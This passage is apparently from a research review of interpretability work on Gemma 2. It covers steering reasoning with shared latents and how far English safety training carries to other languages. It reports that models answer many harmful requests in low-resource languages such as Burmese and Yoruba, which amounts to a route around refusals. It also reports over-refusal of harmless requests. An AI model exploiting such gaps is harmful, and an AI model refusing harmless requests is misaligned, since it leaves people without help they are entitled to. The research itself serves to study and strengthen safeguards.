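$$\Delta h = \alpha \sum_{s \in C} \left(\bar f_s^{\,\text{English}} - \bar f_s^{\,\text{Korean}}\right) d_s$$

Here $C$ is the set of selected latents, $\bar f_s$ is a latent's mean activation over correct solutions in each language, $d_s$ is its decoder direction, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The table shows accuracy without and with steering, with English as the source of the latents.

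| Test | English | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 56.9% | 48.2 → 49.2 | 49.2 → 52.4 | 48.2 → 51.8 | – |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 89.6% | 78.4 → 82.4 | 76.4 → 78.4 | – | 75.6 → 79.2 |
| MMLU-ProX (psychology) | 57.3% | 32.7 → 33.3 | 17.7 → 23.3 | 40.7 → 42.4 | 8.3 → 10.3 |

Accuracy rose in all ten cases, but most of the gains are small in absolute terms. The Thai gain on MATH500 is three problems out of 311, and the Swahili gain on MMLU-ProX only brings the model up to about chance on ten-option questions. Results with Spanish latents and for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B were also positive.

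The model usually kept writing in the intended language, so it wasn't simply switching to English. The clearest exception involved Spanish latents on MATH500, where the share of Vietnamese sentences fell from 99.0% to 89.7%.

The controls are less clear. Song and colleagues ran them on MATH500 with English as the source. The first five rows of the table give accuracy in the target language. The last two give accuracy in English after suppressing either the latents selected for each language pair or random latents. English accuracy was 56.9% without any intervention.

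| Intervention | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| selected latents | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| random latents | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| most frequent candidates | 46.0% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| selected latents, opposite direction | 46.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| English, selected latents suppressed | 54.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| English, random latents suppressed | 55.2% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

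In Vietnamese, steering random latents helped slightly more than steering the selected ones. Across the three languages, random latents changed accuracy by −0.4, −2.4 and +4.1 points, so an arbitrary change can shift the score as much as the method does. Long chains of reasoning probably make these shifts larger, since one different token early on can lead to a different answer.

The results for English are more persuasive. Suppressing random latents lowered scores by 1.4 to 1.8 points, while suppressing the selected ones lowered them by 2.9 to 6.8. The model seems to rely on the latents selected for Korean and Vietnamese when it reasons in English, but for Thai the difference between suppressing selected and random latents is only about one point.

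Song and colleagues also selected the latents using problems from the same benchmarks they used to measure the gains, and they mention no separate test problems. Some of the improvement could be specific to the problems used for selection. They did apply the latents selected for Korean and for Thai to Bengali and Telugu. Both sets raised Bengali accuracy on MGSM from 75.6% to 78.8%, but Telugu accuracy rose by less than a point. MGSM has the same problems in every language, so this tests transfer to a new language but not to new problems.

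To show that the latents are shared, Song and colleagues examined the 28 they had selected for English and Korean. Twenty-five were active in both languages, and the other three responded only to the English words "of", "the" and "to". Many of the shared latents were less active in Korean. One reached 63.6 in English but only 28.0 in Korean, on the word for "need". Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model activates its reasoning mechanisms too weakly in Korean.

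The selection method would tend to produce this pattern anyway, because it keeps latents that dominate at some point in English and never do in the failed Korean solutions. The dictionary's mostly English training could also lower activations in Korean. Because the steering changed all the selected latents together, it doesn't show which of them help with reasoning, or whether any single one does the same work in both languages. The experiment supports the idea that some useful directions carry over from English, but it is a much weaker test of individual latents than the experiment on latent 5717.

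### Testing a candidate in practice

A latent that is active in many languages may be a shared mechanism, but only interventions in each language can show whether it is. The tests should include some languages that weren't used to find the latent. It also helps to measure an outcome close to the latent's proposed function. For latent 5717, the rate of non-translations was more informative than translation quality alone.

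The intervention should be the same size in each language. Otherwise, the results will mix how active the latent is in a language with how much the model responds to it there. Reporting the latent's normal activation alongside its effect helps readers distinguish the two. Useful comparisons include other latents that recur in the same languages and random directions of the same length, sampled enough times to show how much the score varies by chance.

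It is harder to interpret the result when removing a latent has no effect in one language. The latent may be almost inactive in that language, or other latents may carry the same signal. Adding a fixed amount of the latent tests the first possibility, and removing several candidate latents together tests the second. Both tests are worth trying before concluding that the model uses a different mechanism in that language.

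## Judging whether safety training carries across languages

Gemma 2's developers tuned it only on English examples, including those that teach it to refuse harmful requests. If this training doesn't carry over to other languages, the model is less safe for people who use it in those languages, and tests in English won't reveal the problem.

This makes Gemma 2 close to a natural test of the question, though an imperfect one. *Gemma 2* reports that the developers also filtered the pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. That text may have included other chatbots' refusals in many languages, so a refusal in Korean could come partly from pretraining as well as from the English tuning.

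### How often Gemma 2 refuses in other languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave the instruction-tuned 9B model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, machine-translated from English, in each of 23 languages. They classed languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, as high-resource and those that make up less than 0.1% as low-resource.

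| Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.9% | 2.0% |
| Average of 10 high-resource languages | 94.5% | 1.7% |
| Average of 7 medium-resource languages | 92.5% | 1.6% |
| Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% |
| Khmer | 74.3% | 5.4% |
| Amharic | 72.7% | 14.4% |
| Sinhala | 67.0% | 5.8% |
| Yoruba | 66.6% | 30.4% |
| Burmese | 54.9% | 3.8% |

In the medium-resource languages, which include Arabic, Hindi and Korean, Gemma refused only about five percentage points less often than in English. Its refusal rate averaged 70.3% across the six low-resource languages, compared with 32.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 28.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

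In Yoruba, Gemma also refused almost a third of the harmless requests, so many of its "refusals" probably come from not understanding the request. The failure is clearer in Burmese, where Gemma rarely refused harmless requests but answered 45% of the harmful ones. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When Aziz and colleagues translated the harmful requests back into English, the Sinhala ones matched the originals better than the Thai ones did, yet Gemma refused 67.0% in Sinhala and 92.8% in Thai.

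The rates also depend on how the answers are judged. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which tended to overcount refusals when they checked it against human labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested the same Gemma model on what appear to be the same 572 requests, but translated the answers into English and used a safety classifier. Their figures imply refusal rates of 99.6% in English, 92.1% in Korean and 43.4% in Yoruba. The Yoruba rate is 23 points below Aziz and colleagues' estimate. Refusal rates clearly differ between languages, but the size of the gap in the weakest languages is uncertain.

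Translated requests may also understate the problem, because they test only harms that somebody first described in English. Aziz and colleagues tested Gemma on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages that includes locally written ones about topics such as religious tensions and regional separatism. Gemma refused 14.9% of the requests. This rate doesn't isolate the effect of language, because many of the requests are less blatant than asking for help with a crime and there is no English version for comparison. It still suggests that English refusal training covers local harms badly.

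The gap also appears outside Gemma and in larger models. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark designed to test frontier models in four West African languages, refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%.

### Why shared latents suggest transfer but can't prove it

Suppose one latent is active on harmful requests in both English and Burmese. If English training strengthens the link between that latent and refusal, the model should also refuse harmful requests in Burmese more often. This is the main reason to look for shared safety latents, but the argument can fail in several ways.

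One possibility is that the latent is too weak in Burmese. Suppose its activation is 10 on an English request and 4 on the Burmese translation, and the model refuses when the activation times some weight exceeds 3. English training raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.5. The product rises from 2 to 5 in English, so the model starts refusing, but only from 0.8 to 2 in Burmese, so it still doesn't refuse. The latent is shared and training strengthened its effect in both languages, but only English users see a difference.

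A shared latent may also have little effect on refusal in either language, as with most of the recurring translation candidates. And if pretraining produced the sharing, finding it in the finished model doesn't show what the safety training changed. A lack of shared latents doesn't rule out transfer either, because a mostly English dictionary might represent one shared mechanism with different latents in different languages.

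Aziz and colleagues found a signal much like the weak Burmese one. They used the ten high-resource languages to learn a single direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests, then scored requests in the other languages by how far their activations extend along it. In most languages, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model usually failed to refuse. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The models apparently represent the harm, but too weakly to trigger refusal reliably.

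They then used a small classifier to identify harmful requests, and pushed the model's activations along this direction for those requests. This raised Gemma's average refusal rate in the six low-resource languages from 70.3% to 84.3% without any examples from those languages, and to 90.8% when they calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near 10%.

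Some harmful requests still got an answer. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these, so they never received the push. In Qwen, 68% had received it and the model answered anyway. Pushing Gemma along this direction therefore leads it to refuse even in Burmese and Amharic. But a strong enough push might make a model refuse almost anything, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma normally uses this direction when it handles Burmese requests.

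### Finding safety latents in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked for such latents directly. They compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Their questions came from TechHazardQA, an English set of 7,745 potentially harmful questions about technology, many of them indirect or ethically ambiguous. They machine-translated the questions into the other languages.

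Each model answered the questions, and three language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. For every latent at every layer, Upadhyaya and Sikdar took its score at the last token of the prompt and computed its mutual information with the verdict, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the verdict. For each layer and language, they kept the five latents whose scores best predict a harmful answer (*harm latents*) and the five whose scores best predict a safe one (*safe-response latents*). They similarly chose five language latents by how well each one distinguishes a language from the other seven.

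The labels describe the model's answers, not the questions. If Gemma answers dangerous programming questions more readily than dangerous chemistry questions, a latent for programming could qualify as a harm latent.

They compared these sets with two measures. One is Jaccard overlap, which Verma and colleagues used to compare scripts. If the German and Chinese sets share three of their five latents, they contain seven different latents between them, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Sharing four would give 0.67, and sharing one would give 0.11. Two random sets of five from a dictionary of 16,384 would almost never share any.

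Jaccard overlap gives no credit to two different latents that point in nearly the same direction, so they also used decoder cosine. For each latent in one set, they find the latent in the other set whose decoder direction is most similar, and then average these best matches:

$$\mathrm{DecCos}(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\ \max_{j \in B}\ \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

A latent in both sets matches itself perfectly, so it contributes 1. Random directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.02 on this measure.

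### Which languages share safety latents in Gemma

In Gemma, the scores predicted the verdict best in the last third of the network for every language. These are the peak layers, out of 0 to 41:

| | Arabic | German | English | Hindi | Indonesian | Russian | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm latents | 34 | 39 | 40 | 39 | 39 | 30 | 39 | 28 |
| Safe-response latents | 35 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 34 | 33 |

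Upadhyaya and Sikdar note that the safe-response peak comes before the harm peak in five of the eight languages, the reverse of the usual order in Llama and Qwen. In four of those five, the peaks are only one or two layers apart, so the order may not mean much.

Languages shared the most latents earlier in the network. The table gives averages over the middle third (layers 14 to 27) or the last third (28 to 41).

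| Latents | Layers | Languages | Jaccard overlap | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-response | middle | German and Chinese | 0.429 | 0.616 |
| harm | middle | German and Russian | 0.314 | 0.494 |
| harm | middle | Vietnamese and Indonesian | 0.301 | 0.478 |
| harm | late | Indonesian and Chinese | 0.299 | 0.452 |
| harm or safe-response | late | English and any other | at most 0.042 | at most 0.101 |

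The decoder cosine of 0.616 for German and Chinese is the highest for safe-response latents in any model's middle layers. However, the cosine depends partly on how many latents the two languages share. Sharing three of five latents would by itself give a cosine of 0.6, so most of the 0.616 probably comes from identical latents, and the remaining German and Chinese latents may point in unrelated directions.

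In the last third of the layers, most pairs of languages shared almost no safe-response latents, although such latents predict best there. One possible reason is that the model selects the first word of its answer at the last token of the prompt. A late safe-response latent in German could partly represent an opening such as "Ich kann" ("I can", as in "I cannot"), which would predict a refusal very well in German but be useless in Chinese. The decision to refuse could then be shared across languages in the middle layers and turned into German or Chinese wording later.

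English is the most isolated language in the last third, in all three models. This looks awkward for the idea that English training reaches other languages through shared latents, since English is the language of the training. But there are at least three other explanations:

- The dictionary may divide English into narrower latents than other languages.
- The questions in the other seven languages all came from the same machine translation system, which may have given them features in common that the English originals lack.
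- Gemma may have given too few harmful answers in English to identify the right latents. In Wang and colleagues' test, it complied with only 0.4% of harmful English requests.

To help with the last of these, one could split the English questions in half, choose five latents from each half, and measure their overlap as a baseline. If the two halves overlapped by only 0.1, an overlap of 0.04 with German would be weak evidence of isolation. For German, the same test would show how close 0.429 is to the highest value one could expect.

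### What suppressing harm latents does to the language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also asked whether safety latents point in directions similar to those of language latents. If they do, an intervention meant to make Hindi answers safer might also stop the model from writing in Hindi.

In Llama and Qwen, harm latents and language latents became more similar towards the end of the network, with average decoder cosines of about 0.30 and 0.34 in the last third. In Gemma they became less similar. For six of the eight languages, the two sets shared no latents there, and decoder cosines were between 0.077 and 0.129.

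They then suppressed the five harm latents at one layer while each model wrote the first 100 tokens of its answers to Hindi questions. The "similarity" column gives the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of Hindi harm latents and Hindi language latents.

| Model and layer | Similarity | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Fully fluent answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
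| Gemma 2 9B, layer 39 | 0.041 | 10.86% | 7.54% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 26 | 0.518 | 27.16% | 8.21% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 21 | 0.541 | 50.93% | 19.64% | 79.3% |

Gemma kept writing in Hindi, while the share of Hindi fell substantially in Llama and Qwen, as the similarities predicted. But the intervention also had a much weaker effect in Gemma, where it removed 31% of the harmful answers, compared with 70% in Llama and 61% in Qwen. A weaker intervention would be expected to disturb the language less, so a fair comparison would adjust the strength until harmful answers fell by the same proportion in each model.

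If the rates come from all 1,500 questions set aside for these tests, Gemma gave about 50 fewer harmful answers, too many to be chance. It is less certain that the harm latents were responsible. The judges were told to count incoherent answers as safe, so damaged text can look like improved safety, especially in Llama and Qwen. The method also replaced each activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error, and that error may be large in Hindi. Running the model on the reconstruction with no latents suppressed would separate the effect of reconstruction from the effect of suppression. Suppressing five random latents would be a further control.

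Another experiment gives some support to these doubts. At layer 19, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the Vietnamese safe-response latents and replaced the Vietnamese harm latents with Chinese ones. The share of harmful answers fell in all three models, from 9.71% to 7.86% in Gemma, although going by the latents' labels, the change should not have made the answers safer.

Again, the more similar a model's Vietnamese and Chinese latents were, the more its output language changed. Llama had the lowest decoder cosine (0.028) and kept writing in Vietnamese. Gemma's was 0.223, and its share of Vietnamese fell by about 5 percentage points. Qwen had the highest (0.809) and largely switched to Chinese. Decoder cosine may therefore be a useful warning of side effects, although the evidence is a handful of experiments on three models. Each experiment changed only five latents at a single layer, so the results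 provide little evidence about larger interventions.

### Whether the contrast comes from Gemma or its dictionaries

Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the relation between safety and language depends on the model's architecture, but the dictionaries they used also differ between models. For Llama and Qwen, they trained new dictionaries on the instruction-tuned models, and 35% of the training text was real conversations with chatbots. For Gemma, they used the Gemma Scope dictionaries made for the *base* model, at all 42 layers. The dictionaries also differ in design and size, with 16,384 latents each for Gemma, about 33,000 for Llama and 115,000 for Qwen.

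A base-model dictionary may lack latents for refusal, so the five best predictors in Gemma could be topic latents, which would have little similarity to language latents. That would produce the separation attributed to Gemma, and it could also explain why suppressing the harm latents had a small effect.

Instruction-tuned dictionaries exist for layers 9, 20 and 31, one in each third of the network. Repeating the analysis at these layers with both the base and instruction-tuned dictionaries would take little work and would show whether the middle-layer sharing and late separation survive instruction tuning. Training a Llama dictionary on the base model would allow the same comparison in Llama.

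### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues studied this question without a sparse dictionary. They looked for a single refusal direction in each language in several models, including the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and found that the directions for different languages are roughly parallel. A direction learned from one language in which the model reliably refuses also controls refusal in the others, whatever their script or family. In Gemma, strengthening the English direction reduced harmful answers to zero in most of the 14 languages.

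Yoruba was an exception, as strengthening the direction only halved the rate of harmful answers, from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests inside the model. Their silhouette scores, which measure how clearly points fall into separate clusters, give this limited support. Gemma's scores were 0.31 for English, 0.28 for Thai and 0.23 for Yoruba, a modest decline compared with the collapse in refusal. In Llama, Yoruba had a higher score than German (0.32 against 0.22), although Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Aziz and colleagues found low scores along the harmfulness direction, which seem a better explanation because a model with low scores can separate the two kinds of request and still fail to refuse.

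Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found that the amount of transfer varies by language. Ivanova tested only Qwen 2.5 14B, not Gemma 2. Without intervention, that model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction almost eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian but only about halved them in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions learned from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

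The English direction's effect on other languages matters most for judging English safety training, and Ivanova found an effect in all three languages. The result is therefore less discouraging here than it is for the claim that every language's direction is equivalent. The refusal signals for Bashkir and Tajik also resembled the English one most closely at layers other than the one used for the test, so comparing languages at a single layer can miss similarities. It would be worth checking whether the same is true of English safety latents in Gemma.

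### Strengthening the shared parts

If languages share the components that make a model safe, training those components should improve safety in several languages at once. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and identified a set of neurons, under 0.3% of the total, that matter for refusal in both English and another language. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, extended the idea from single neurons to *pathways*, the connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers, and included the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B among the models they studied.

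Miao and colleagues trained only the 0.46% of Gemma's parameters that lie on the English safety pathways. The training examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Gemma answered on two benchmarks, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

| Training | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
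| none | 3.80% | 12.32% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 2.92% | 11.17% |
| shared neurons (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 1.00% | 3.30% |
| English pathways, English examples only | 1.16% | 3.87% |
| English pathways, English and translated examples | 0.19% | 2.29% |

On MultiJail, which has 315 requests per language, the full method reduced harmful answers from 194 to 36. Gemma did not become noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless questions. Its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, went from 0.8% to 0.4%. But XSTest is in English, so it wouldn't detect excessive refusal in Korean or Swahili.

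The row for English examples only is the closest existing test of the main question on Gemma. Training on these examples achieved 73% of the full method's improvement on AdvBench-x and 84% on MultiJail. Little of this improvement can come from English itself. Gemma already answered so few harmful requests in English that reducing them to zero would lower the MultiJail average by only half a point, whereas the average fell by 8.5 points. English-only safety training therefore made Gemma safer in other languages, assuming that this test used the same five languages, as the identical starting averages suggest.

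The same training helped Qwen 3 8B much less. After training on English examples only, it still answered 23.4% of the MultiJail requests, no better than before. Adding translated examples reduced this to 8.3%.

Safety training also carried over to a language left out of a training set that included several others. Miao and colleagues left out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali in turn and tested Gemma on the missing language. The average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Korean improved the most in relative terms, from 10.2% to 1.9%, while Bengali improved only from 13.0% to 7.3%. But the untrained model's Bengali rate was 13.0% in this test and 20.3% in the main one, so differences of a few points between tests may not mean much.

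It is less clear that the pathways are essential. Training an equal number of random pathways did much worse, so the choice of parameters matters when so few are trained. But LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters, equalled the pathway method on Gemma's MultiJail average (2.54% for both, over a larger set of languages) and came close on AdvBench-x (0.38% against 0.24%). Gemma seems to generalise refusal training well even when the training isn't restricted to the shared parts.

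Miao and colleagues also explain why sharing alone doesn't guarantee transfer. Let $L_{\text{English}}$ and $L_{\text{other}}$ be the losses on refusal examples in English and in another language. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which changing the parameters increases a loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in the other language's loss is approximately

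$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{other}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{English}} + \alpha\,\|\nabla L_{\text{other}}\|^2\right)$$

where the gradients cover only the shared parameters, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to training examples in the other language. With English examples only, $\alpha$ is zero and everything depends on the dot product. Suppose there are two shared parameters and the English gradient is (3, 1). If the Korean gradient is (1, 2), the dot product is 5, so English training also reduces the Korean loss. If the Korean gradient is (1, −4), the dot product is −1 and English training makes Korean slightly worse, even though both languages use the same two parameters.

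They checked this indirectly, by comparing how neurons on the shared pathways distinguish harmful from harmless requests in each language. In all three models, other languages resembled English more on the shared pathways than on random ones. Measuring the gradients would test this more directly.

### Universal, partly shared, or dependent on the model

These results allow three readings. Refusal could be universal, with one mechanism that works equally well in every language. It could be partly shared, with a common mechanism that activates more reliably in some languages than in others. Or the extent of sharing could vary too much between models to allow any general statement.

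The universal reading fits Gemma's behaviour in about 17 languages with plenty of web text, but not in Burmese. Gemma answers nearly half of harmful requests in Burmese, yet almost always refuses once something strengthens the signal. One would expect this if the mechanism were partly shared and its final stage worked in Burmese but received too weak an input. The middle-layer sharing that Upadhyaya and Sikdar found also supports this explanation, but it is weaker evidence because it depends on five latents per layer and a base-model dictionary.

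The models differ greatly. Gemma refuses 73% of harmful requests in Amharic, while Llama refuses 10% and Qwen 4%. The same partly shared mechanism in all three models would produce such differences if Llama and Qwen understood Amharic less well or had weaker refusal training to begin with. The late separation of safety and language latents is the result most likely to be peculiar to Gemma, but it is also the one most likely to be affected by the difference in dictionaries.

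Gemma 2 9B most plausibly uses a mechanism that is partly shared across languages. The evidence doesn't show that English safety training acts through the shared latents, because everyone who has studied them looked only at the finished model.

### The missing experiment

Testing whether safety training carries across languages would require following the same latents through English-only safety training. The released base and instruction-tuned models are a poor pair for this because they differ in much more than safety. A better design would tune two copies of the base model on the same ordinary English instructions, adding refusals of harmful English requests to the training data of only one copy. The difference between the copies would then be due to the safety training.

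The experimenter would choose candidate latents before the safety training, using one dictionary that reconstructs both copies well in every language tested. In each copy and each language, they would measure how active the latents are on harmful requests, how much adding a fixed amount of each latent raises refusal, and how often the model refuses without any intervention. Burmese would be a good test language, and the possible results have fairly clear meanings:

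| | Refusal rises in Burmese | Refusal doesn't rise in Burmese |
|---|---|---|
| The latents' effect on refusal grows in Burmese | English training probably transfers through the shared latents | the shared latents transfer the training, but too weakly to change behaviour |
| The latents' effect on refusal doesn't grow in Burmese | the training transfers by another route | the training stays in English and similar languages |

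Miao and colleagues' English-only training run provides part of the evidence, because it measured harmful answers in several languages before and after training. The model had already learned to refuse before the run, so the results can only show how additional safety training carries over to other languages. Anyone who repeats the run could apply Gemma Scope's instruction-tuned dictionaries to the model before and after training and see which latents changed.
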